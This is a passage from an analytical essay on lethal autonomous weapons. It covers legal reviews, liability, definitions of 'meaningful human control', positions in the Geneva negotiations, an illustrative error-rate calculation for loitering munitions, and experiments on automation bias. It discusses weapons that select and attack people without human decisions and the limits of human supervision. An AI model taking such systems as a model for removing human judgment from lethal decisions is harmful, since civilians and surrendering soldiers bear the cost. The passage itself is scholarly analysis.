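Schmitt and Thurnher accept that, for the foreseeable future, software won't be able to make the subjective judgments the law requires. They argue that this doesn't make autonomous weapons unlawful, because people make those judgments earlier. Programmers decide how much doubt or civilian harm should stop the weapon from firing, and the commander then decides whether those settings suit the time and place. A court would ask whether the commander's decision was reasonable, given how accurate the weapon was, how fast the situation was changing and how much doubt there was. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) likewise rejects any requirement that the machine assess whether a target is lawful.

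One strength of this view is that it accounts for weapons that almost everybody accepts. Pilots fire missiles at aircraft beyond visual range, and some air-launched cruise missiles can fly 2,000 miles. Gunners do nothing wrong if a soldier tries to surrender while their shell is in the air, provided they had no reason to expect it.

One difference is that the munition selects the man after he has raised his hands. The gunners couldn't have called back their shell, but the munition was still collecting information that might have saved him. Schmitt and Thurnher partly address this. They write that as more time passes after the last human input, the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows, and her decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable. By that test, she would have a much better defence if she had launched the munition for two minutes at soldiers firing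 at her than for thirty minutes at a unit running out of ammunition.

Russia also considers existing law sufficient. In 2021 it told the Geneva group that the law of war fully applies to highly autonomous weapons and does not need to be modernised. In its view, the officer who assigns the mission is responsible, and each state may decide for itself how people exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Russian delegates said in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control", then the leading phrase in the Geneva drafts, had no general relation to international law. The chair's December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS text described such judgment and control as "needed" for compliance with the law.

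Russian officials also claim that autonomous weapons can improve compliance with the law. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), contrasts this claim with Russia's conduct in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. Casualties from such drones had risen by 120 per cent in a year. Some of the drones trail a fibre-optic cable that gives the pilot full control until impact, and Mako reports that Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians deliberately. Russia's conduct is strong evidence against trusting its assurances, but weak evidence for requiring a human decision, since a person was making one in the worst of these cases.

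Both camps accept that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that its duties fall on people and states, not machines. They agree that a weapon nobody can direct at a military objective is already unlawful, that some autonomous weapons are lawful in some places, and that whoever launches one must understand what it is likely to do. They disagree about how specific that understanding must be and whether existing rules make this clear enough. The United States told the UN in 2024 that the law "already provides the applicable framework" and that governments should spell out how it applies. The ICRC replies that governments draw different limits from the same rules, so only new rules would give commanders and manufacturers certainty.

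On this evidence, the law already requires a human decision to attack, but probably not a human choice of each target. For weapons that attack people, the ICRC has the stronger argument, because a commander can rarely predict who will still be fighting when the weapon reaches them.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Some of these questions should come up years before a launch. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy calls for two legal reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before formal development and another before troops receive it.

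According to Schmitt and Thurnher, US Air Force lawyers ask whether a treaty or custom specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon, whether it would cause superfluous injury, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. The lawyers consider the weapon's intended use, not every possible misuse. They generally leave out proportionality and precautions, which depend on the circumstances of each attack. A review could therefore approve the munition without showing that anyone should launch it at those trees. None of these questions mentions surrender, although Article 36 covers every applicable rule of international law. If an army buys a munition to hunt infantry, its lawyers should ask what the munition does when a soldier tries to surrender.

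A review depends on predicting how the weapon will behave, and machine learning makes that harder. If the manufacturer retrains the munition's recognition software every month to keep up with new camouflage, results from testing the March version on hundreds of staged surrenders may not hold for the April version. Retraining can change how a model treats images that nobody meant to affect. The ICRC says a state must carry out a new review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, and Schmitt and Thurnher say any significant modification requires one. In wartime, lawyers and test engineers might struggle to keep pace with the updates, and it isn't obvious which ones count as significant.

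A weapon that keeps learning after launch is a harder case, because the version that attacks may be untested. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful everywhere. It has a similar worry about complex swarms, whose behaviour a commander could predict only as a set of probabilities.

American officials put more faith in testing. They argued in 2019 that governments have every incentive to build reliable weapons, and that software updates could make a weapon better at avoiding civilians. They also warned that a weapon may cause unexpected problems if troops use it in ways its developers did not plan or test for. Both points seem right, but they conflict, because an update that fixes a fault also makes earlier tests less informative. Each government reviews its own weapons, so other countries have little way of knowing how thorough the reviews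 are.

### Can public conscience make a weapon unlawful?

The Martens clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" even when no treaty covers their situation. The International Court of Justice has recognised the clause as customary law and called it an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology.

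Some opponents of autonomous weapons hope the clause could make these weapons unlawful even if they complied with every other rule. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that, by its own terms, the clause applies only to matters that treaties do not cover. They argue that treaties and custom now regulate weapons in such detail that the clause alone is exceptionally unlikely to make one unlawful. Russia told the UN in 2025 that humanity and public conscience cannot be the "sole sufficient condition" for restricting a type of weapon. Mako reports that Russia nevertheless includes the clause among the existing rules it considers sufficient.

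The clause would add little for the man who surrendered, since Article 41 already protects him. It matters more for the soldier beside him who kept his rifle, because a machine may lawfully kill that soldier without anyone having considered him. Critics who appeal to dignity object to this. Lawyers dispute whether it is a "case not covered" by treaties, and both sides have respectable arguments. Courts also have no agreed way to measure public conscience. They could look at opinion polls, UN votes or the statements of religious leaders, but a government that wanted the weapons could question any of them. The clause is therefore more useful as a reason to negotiate a ban than as a ban in itself.

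### Who could be liable?

Robert Sparrow's moral argument about the responsibility gap has a legal counterpart. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that war crimes generally require someone to have acted "willfully", which means intentionally or recklessly. If the commander whose munition killed a surrendering man knew that it could not recognise surrender and expected men to surrender, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. If she had instead read test reports showing that it nearly always held its fire when a man raised his hands, she probably committed no crime. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably cause some serious violations that nobody intended or recklessly risked, and that nobody should go to prison for those.

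The commander's own superiors could be liable under command responsibility, the rule that officers answer for their soldiers' crimes. Its modern form dates from the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that the rule can't apply when the subordinate is a machine, because a machine has no state of mind and so can't commit a crime. Schmitt and Thurnher instead apply the rule to the commander who uses the machine. A general who knew that she was about to launch an unlawful attack, and did nothing, would be liable whatever weapon she used. Both arguments seem correct, but the general's liability depends on a crime by the commander, so the rule wouldn't make the general liable if the commander had acted reasonably.

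In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes the idea that mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them, will always leave gaps in accountability. This is a useful corrective, because soldiers with rifles also kill people by mistake, and courts could demand more care from those who plan attacks, with or without AI.

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued in November 2026 that the law treats each attack as the result of a distinct decision, but that when a drone is jammed or unobserved, nobody makes a decision about the victim. His example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. They "selected a target category, not a victim", he writes. The drone flew without any link to them, steered by experimental AI on a commercially available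 Nvidia chip, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

It would be hard to prove that anybody intended the deaths in this case, but existing law may still help. A prosecutor could start with the decisions to attack a gas station, which is normally a civilian object, and to send an experimental weapon to a place where civilians were likely to be. The rules on intent would be a bigger obstacle if the operators had chosen a plainly military target and tested the drone well.

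Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that make them. Schmitt and Thurnher reject the idea that designers could be guilty of war crimes unless they built the weapon to commit them. Rethinking SLIC notes that civil claims for negligence or strict liability don't require the same guilty state of mind, so a company might have to pay for a defect without being guilty of a crime. Victims would first need evidence of the defect, but companies guard the relevant software as a trade secret.

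The state is the most promising defendant, because it can owe reparations for a breach of international law even when no individual is guilty. Courts developed modern accident law in response to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and Crootof's *War Torts* proposes something similar for autonomous weapons. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of war for which the state must answer, alongside criminal trials for people who acted willfully. A state that had to pay for its weapons' mistakes would have a reason to test them better. A later article with the same main title, *War Torts* (Crootof 2022), addresses a wider gap, which is that nobody owes civilians compensation for harm from lawful attacks. State liability would be hard to enforce, because few governments at war volunteer to compensate the other side.

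The 2016 proposal would fit the case of the man in the trees better than the later one, which concerns civilians. His family's government would have to prove that the commander's side unlawfully killed a man who had surrendered, but not what she intended. It would still need evidence that his hands were up. Recordings of the kind Heyns recommended could provide that evidence, but the explosion that killed him also destroyed the munition's pictures unless it had transmitted them before it struck.

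## What would meaningful human control consist of?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine was less firm. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

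In *Killer Robots* (April 2013), the group Article 36 pressed the government to say how much control it had promised. The group argued that setting a few parameters could not be enough, because people would do that for even the most autonomous weapon. It called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". At a minimum, it said, the operator and planners must have information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

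Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 (2016), explained why the group had not defined "meaningful human control" more closely. The phrase rests on the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. Moyes argued that anyone who accepts both must agree that people need some substantial degree of control, and can then negotiate over how much. "Meaningful" is a placeholder for the definition that negotiators must supply. He said that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would need defining just as much, but he preferred "meaningful" because it is general and suggests something human, not bureaucratic.

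The phrase "meaningful human control" is easy to support because it is open, but governments can endorse it while meaning different things. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, the phrase might mean control over weapons, over the functions of selecting and engaging targets, or over each attack. A crew that can recall a munition at any moment controls the weapon, but it has little control over the attack if nobody can see what the munition is about to hit.

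### Conditions before, during and after an attack

Moyes and Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State universities, supplied some of the missing content by setting out four conditions in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016).

The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. If it malfunctions, it should lose its abilities gradually rather than fail catastrophically, and ordinary users in the field should be able to find out what goals and limits it is following. The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the place where it will operate. A person must start the attack while that information is still current, and must have some means of intervening in time. Identifiable people must face consequences for what they do or fail to do, and so must the organisations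 that produced the system.

These conditions apply before, during and after the use of force. Designers and trainers do much of the work of meeting them in peacetime, commanders apply the results to a particular place and time, and investigators deal with failures. Commanders depend on the peacetime work because they can't predict what a weapon will do if its makers never established where it works.

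Roff and Moyes's most original argument is about the word "attack". The law of war imposes duties for each attack but doesn't specify how far apart the targets may be or how long an attack may last. If armies came to treat a week of autonomous strikes across a province as one attack, a commander could comply by making a single judgment about the whole week, and much less human judgment would go into following the same rules. They therefore insist on control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgment. A general's approval of the campaign would not be enough, and a weapon could not go from one attack to the next without a new human decision.

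This is a serious answer to governments that say compliance with existing law is enough. But it needs a definition of a single attack, which Roff and Moyes admit they can't supply, since one attack can involve several strikes on several objects. They also leave the question of how much predictability or information is sufficient to be settled politically. And they allow either a person or another system to make the timely intervention. That is realistic for missile defence, where people are too slow, but it means that part of "human control" could consist of one machine monitoring another.

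By these conditions, the commander whose munition circles over the trees for thirty minutes has probably lost control of the attack by the time the soldier surrenders, because her information is out of date and she can't act on anything new.

### How closely must a person supervise?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, focused on the human operator. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he adapted research on how people supervise machinery and ranked five arrangements from most to least human control.

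| What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|
| Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| Chooses from a list of targets supplied by a program | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| Approves a target selected by a program | Unacceptable |
| Has a limited time to veto a target selected by a program | Unacceptable |
| Plays no part while a program selects and attacks | Unacceptable |

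The verdicts depend on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, tend to accept suggestions and overlook missing evidence. In one of Sharkey's examples, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter until somebody looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Deliberation can correct the mistake, but stress and haste easily disrupt it. An operator who only has to approve a suggestion will therefore tend to accept it, which is known as automation bias. Sharkey cites an experiment with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles, one of several studies of how people use such systems. He also objects to a veto on legal grounds, because if an attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it, civilians lose the protection that doubt would otherwise give them.

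Sharkey concludes that the person needs full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack, the ability to notice and react to later changes, active mental involvement, enough time to deliberate, and a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. These conditions would rule out much more than autonomous weapons. An officer who approves names from a system like Lavender in a few seconds does not meet them, even though a human formally makes every decision.

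The test also seems to rule out some things that almost nobody wants to ban, such as artillery fire at a map reference and automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. To avoid this, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules that make the required level of human control depend on how the weapon is used. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks, and the "then" part states which level of control the law requires. Under such rules, a brief chance to veto might be enough for shooting down missiles at sea, while a person would have to choose each target in a town.

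The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) gave an example of why such rules would be useful. One system shoots down incoming shells, and another also fires back at whoever launched them. Both select and engage targets without human intervention. Good design and continued supervision may be enough for the interception, but before the counterattack somebody has to find out what is at the source of the fire, which could be a gun beside a school, and judge whether firing back would be lawful. Such rules would still need a default for situations nobody foresaw, and the cautious choice would be a high level of control, with exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

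### Machines that respond to reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, draw on theories of free will and argue that having a human in the loop is not enough. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons, even if that process is subject to cause and effect. Handing a task to a machine therefore doesn't automatically remove human responsibility.

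Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Their "tracing" condition requires that every outcome can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Suppose a munition searching for armoured vehicles finds one marked with a red cross that is evacuating the wounded. The commander has a strong reason to spare it. If the munition recognises the red cross and flies on, it has tracked that reason. If it attacks, an investigator should be able to find the person who accepted a target profile that ignored medical markings, and that person should have been in a position to understand what this meant.

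Unlike Sharkey's levels, these conditions don't require anyone to watch the weapon. A very capable weapon could meet them on its own, but a remotely piloted one could fail them if its pilot didn't know what was on the ground. The munition over the trees fails if it can't respond to a soldier who raises his hands. Engineers could test this by changing one morally important fact at a time and checking whether the weapon's behaviour changes as it should.

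To apply the test, somebody has to list the facts that matter. The 2018 definition refers to the reasons of the people designing and deploying the system. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which tries to make the account usable by engineers, refers to the human moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances". The difference matters if the commander's reasons are bad, because a weapon that carried out her wish to terrorise a village would be under her control in the ordinary sense. Counting only moral reasons avoids calling this meaningful control, but it also turns a dispute about whether an attack was right into a dispute about whether anybody controlled it.

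The 2021 paper proposes four properties. Designers should specify the morally important situations in which the system may operate. The people and the machine should have compatible representations of those situations. Nobody should bear more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify. Explicit links should connect what the machine does to the actions of people who know they are responsible. A reviewer could check some of this from documents, for example by comparing an officer's formal responsibility with the controls and information the officer had.

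*Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that tracking depends on the system perceiving its surroundings well enough to identify qualifying targets, and that the results must be verifiable. It also says tracing becomes difficult when many people and several simple subsystems contribute to one outcome, and a military network is such a case. If one responsible person among hundreds is enough to satisfy the tracing condition, an army could appoint a scapegoat, unless the condition also requires that person to have real authority.

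### Control by an organisation

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch scholar of military targeting, argues from existing military practice that it is a mistake to look for meaningful human control in the cockpit, because the organisation exercises it through many people over a long period. For example, a pilot may be sent to drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud on a building the pilot never sees. Analysts have identified the building, specialists have estimated the blast, lawyers have given advice and a commander has approved the strike. The pilot relies on all of them and can't personally check whether the target is lawful.

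Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the scholar Mark Roorda thinks armies can preserve meaningful control by properly following NATO's existing targeting procedures. They contrast his view with that of Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, who insist that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Umbrello (2021) combines the organisational account with the Delft account in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*. He criticises the debate about "fully autonomous" weapons for ignoring both military planning and the requirements designers must meet.

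Ekelhof is surely right about how modern strikes work, and a definition of control that the pilot in the cloud doesn't meet would also count a lot of ordinary bombing as uncontrolled. It is harder to say what Ekelhof's account would forbid, since every professional army has a targeting process and could therefore say that its weapons are under control. Each specialist in that process may also assume that someone else has checked the difficult point. Roff and Moyes have a related reason for rejecting control that exists only at the higher levels, which is that approving a plan on Monday doesn't involve judging who will be in the street on Thursday.

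A stricter account could name, for each legal question about an attack, such as whether the enemy soldiers are still fighting, the person who answers it, what information that person has and when they answer. For the building under the cloud, an analyst watching a live feed might answer the last question about civilians. For the munition over the trees, nobody answers the question about surrender once it has been launched, and a large staff and a careful plan don't make up for that.

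### Limits on the weapon, the setting and the supervision

In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC published a scheme that turns these ideas into practical measures. SIPRI (2020) focuses on the people who use an autonomous weapon and their control over its consequences. It groups the measures into limits on the weapon, limits on the setting, and human supervision.

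Limits on the weapon cover the types of target it may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, and whether it switches itself off when it reaches those limits. Limits on the setting keep civilians and the weapon apart, for example by confining its use to places without civilians or by setting up barriers, warnings and exclusion zones. Supervision means somebody can watch the weapon and override or deactivate it. These measures can partly replace one another. For example, nobody can supervise a munition without a data link, so its users have to compensate with a smaller area, a shorter flight or a narrower target profile.

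A time limit can reasonably be called "control", even though nobody is controlling anything during that time. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an army sends loitering munitions to search a large area for enemy armoured vehicles. The area contains 6 armoured vehicles and 300 civilian ones. The munitions correctly identify 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles and wrongly classify 1 per cent of the civilian ones as armoured. They scan each vehicle once, and there are enough munitions to attack every vehicle they classify as armoured.

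The army can expect 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 correct attacks and 300 × 0.01 = 3 wrong ones. About 36 per cent of the 8.4 expected attacks are therefore wrong, even though the software correctly identifies 99 per cent of the civilian vehicles it sees. The share is so high because there are so many civilian vehicles.

If the army confines the same munitions to a small area with 5 armoured and 10 civilian vehicles, it can expect 4.5 correct attacks and 0.1 wrong ones, so about 2 per cent of its attacks are wrong. The software is the same, and there is still no person in the loop. The table adds two variations. In the first, twenty more civilian vehicles drive into the small area every hour for ten hours. In the second, engineers tighten the target profile for the large area.

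| Situation | Armoured vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large area | 6 | 300 | 5.4 | 3 | 36% |
| Small area, short search | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Small area, ten hours | 5 | 210 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Large area, stricter profile | 6 | 300 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 7% |

The long search loses most of the benefit of the small area, because traffic brings in new vehicles that the software can misidentify. Under the stricter profile, the munitions are assumed to recognise only 70 per cent of the armoured vehicles but to mistake just one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a target, so the army misses more of the enemy and hits far fewer civilians. On the day of the attack, the people who set the area, the time and the target type can therefore change the result roughly as much as a big advance in software would.

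Moyes makes the same point without numbers. He argues that, in settings of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time reduce predictability and therefore control, although a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. The calculation suggests refining this point, because the number of wrong attacks depends on how many civilian vehicles there are, while the share of attacks that are wrong depends on the ratio of civilian to military vehicles. In an area with 50 armoured and 100 civilian vehicles, the share would be the same 2 per cent as in the small area, but the army should expect to hit a civilian vehicle.

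Such limits reduce the risk but don't remove it. If the errors are independent, the munitions still have roughly a one in ten chance of hitting at least one of the 10 civilian vehicles in the small area. But the errors may not be independent. If the software mistakes one model of farm machine for armour, it may attack every such machine in the area. The 1 per cent figure comes from tests, and an enemy can invalidate it by parking among lorries or disguising its vehicles. The calculation also counts vehicles rather than people, so a bus with forty passengers counts the same as an empty van.

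Limits on place and time also cannot protect an armoured crew that has climbed out to surrender, because the vehicle still matches the target profile. Nor does compliance with the law of war depend on keeping wrong attacks below a set percentage. A commander who expected 2 per cent of attacks to be wrong would still have to call off the attack, if she could, on learning that a column of refugees was approaching. For these reasons, the SIPRI and ICRC scheme includes supervision as well as limits.

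### "Appropriate", "context-appropriate" and "meaningful"

Human judgment and human control are different things, though the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has listed "appropriate levels of human judgement" as a level of human control, alongside "significant control" and "effective control". According to Reaching Critical Will's record of an online meeting in May 2025, Britain described judgment as the ability to decide where, when and how to use a weapon, and control as the means of intervening and limiting its effects. Australia and South Africa also separated the two. A person can have either without the other, as when a commander makes an excellent decision to launch a weapon that she then can't control.

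American policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the 2018 paper on human-machine interaction submitted to the Geneva group, US officials argued that the right level varies by weapon and mission. They gave the example of an operator who controls every part of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgment, because he presses the button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike. This is a fair criticism of the word "control" on its own, but it is less effective against Article 36, whose second premise was that such a person isn't in control.

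The Geneva chair's compromise was the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and makes both depend on the situation. Finland told the group in March 2025 that "context-appropriate" was a necessary caveat if the text said "control", according to the United Nations transcript. Sweden thought the phrase captured the need both for meaningful human control and for adapting it.

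In May 2025 the chair circulated a background paper on the phrase and asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or sometimes allows people to exercise control indirectly beforehand. Human Rights Watch (2025) read the paper as treating a "kill switch" as direct control and pre-set parameters as indirect control. It said that how meaningful a kill switch is depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and cited the paper's caution that the value of pre-set parameters depends on their quality.

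Australia, Brazil, France and Germany replied that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects its target. France wanted limits on time, space and objectives and, in some situations, the ability to deactivate the weapon when feasible. Ireland said systems on the open sea might need less direct control than those in towns. It also said people must exercise more judgment where it is hard to tell fighters from civilians or from soldiers who are out of the fight. Russia accepted similar measures but wanted each state to choose its own.

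Human Rights Watch disagreed about timing. It accepted that control need not be absolute, but said people should exercise it "at the time of attack, not long before", since proportionality can change quickly. It also distrusted the argument that the level of control needed depends on context. It thought the level of control should determine which contexts are acceptable. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that armies could safely fire them at tanks in a desert, but armies that owned them then fired them into towns.

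If a navy sent a munition to hunt warships for three days over an empty stretch of ocean, with no data link, the American standard could permit it, provided the commander had good reasons for the choice of area and settings. The compromise phrase could permit it too, because the context is simple and the limits on the weapon are a form of indirect control. "Meaningful human control", as Human Rights Watch understands it, would not permit it, because the last human decision would come days before the attack.

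Next, suppose the munition has no limits on area or duration and nobody can recall it, but the commander has carefully considered the risks and judged them acceptable. Only the American phrase, read literally, could permit the launch, because it requires judgment and does not mention control over the effects. American policy also requires rigorous testing and compliance with the law of war, so an American commander might still not be allowed to launch it.

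The last case is a weapon in a crowded town that selects its own targets while an operator with a good camera watches and has half a minute to stop each attack. If "meaningful" sets one threshold for all situations, half a minute of informed supervision might meet it. "Context-appropriate" could require more in a town, such as a person choosing every target, and so prohibit what the supposedly stricter phrase would permit. The American phrase could permit or prohibit the weapon, depending on what the Pentagon thought appropriate. Moyes would probably answer that meaningful control already includes information about the town. That answer would show how much depends on the rules that define the phrase. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) likewise calls the characterisation of control more important than the term.

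An agreement can prohibit weapons that lack human control, or it can list measures that states should take to maintain it. According to Digital Watch, a November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement. The chair's draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), said that states "should ensure" such judgement and control through listed measures, including a responsible chain of command and a human assessment of legal obligations. Human Rights Watch wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. A government could accept the same phrase in a list of good practices but reject it in a prohibition.

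### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Australia told the Geneva group in March 2025 that "meaningful human control" was "vague and subject to differing interpretations". Russia called the compromise phrase subjective. The United States said in May that combining judgment and control in a single standard would give states even more room to interpret it differently, and it asked for a detailed statement of existing legal duties and of measures to carry them out. South Korea, which accepted the need for new rules, wanted at least a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed.

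The usual reply is that law routinely relies on imprecise standards. Drivers must take "reasonable" care, and no statute lists everything a reasonable driver does. The law of war requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" civilian harm. Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that nobody can explain exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive, because the question calls for a moral judgment. Governments accept the rule anyway. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise than "meaningful human control".

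The comparison with "reasonable" is weak in one respect, because courts gave that word its content by deciding many cases about drivers, doctors and employers and publishing their reasons. Very few courts examine individual attacks, and armies keep most of the evidence secret. A standard for autonomous weapons would have to get its content from military manuals, weapon reviews and further negotiations, in which each government would interpret the words for itself. The rule on excessive harm has the same problem, and lawyers still disagree about how to apply it after decades of use. Vagueness is therefore a good reason not to adopt the phrase on its own, though it doesn't justify rejecting the phrase altogether.

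Article 36's representatives accept this. In May 2025 they called the competing terms an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific rules to give it substance, and said the chair's draft was supplying them. Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice. By August 2026 the draft contained a paragraph with four specific measures for human judgement and control, which the ICRC welcomed as practical guidance. Delegates changed the main phrase before they adopted the final report. The United States also wants specific measures. The remaining dispute is over whether such measures should come under a general requirement of human control.

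A practical argument for a general requirement of human control is that negotiators can write specific limits only for the weapons they can imagine. If a treaty limited each munition's flight time to thirty minutes, an army could comply by launching a new one every half hour from an automatic container, and so search the same town for a week without another human decision. Commanders would still need the thirty-minute rule to know what to do during an operation, but a lawyer would need the general requirement to object to the container.

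## How well do people control targeting systems in practice?

The practical problems that lead armies to hand parts of an attack to software also make it harder for people to stay in control. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can steer itself and recognise a target keeps going when the link fails, but nobody can then see what it is about to hit or call it off. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that, even after the strike, it may be impossible to establish what a jammed drone attacked.

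Commanders also want to strike before a target moves, and with fewer staff. US forces use the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data from many sensors and picks out possible targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Air forces similarly plan to have a single fighter pilot supervise semi-autonomous drones. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot in a hurry might not notice that one target on a drone's list is a civilian aircraft.

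Joseph Votel, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. In the same article, David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished AI that supports the steps leading to a strike from AI that controls them. That distinction may not hold once people have to work at the software's pace. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the conditions that make autonomy useful also make AI models most fragile and lead operators to trust them too much. Researchers have tested whether operators trust AI too much, with mixed results.

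### What the experiments found

In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people reject a program's advice even though they have good reason to accept it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) is the largest study of both in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

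The participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was right or wrong at random. The instructions described it as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

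Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who had done badly during practice also changed their answers more often.

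These figures measure willingness to follow advice, which differs from automation bias because following good advice is sensible. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the results at the top of the scale probably depend on few people.

The participants were also civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and two colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough for a careful person to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, according to the paper's statistical model.

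Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that distrust was much more common than excessive trust. This is less convincing because the paper seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so many of the supposed rejections may be people keeping an answer that was already right. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about four in nine came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 rounds, close to the paper's count of 516.

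Civilian participants did much worse in experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They saw eight images in succession for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each image as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, then heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

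In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, when a robot disagreed with participants, the 135 in the laboratory reversed their identification of a target 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 online did so 67 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said that it was fallible. However, the researchers say the task is nothing like real military targeting.

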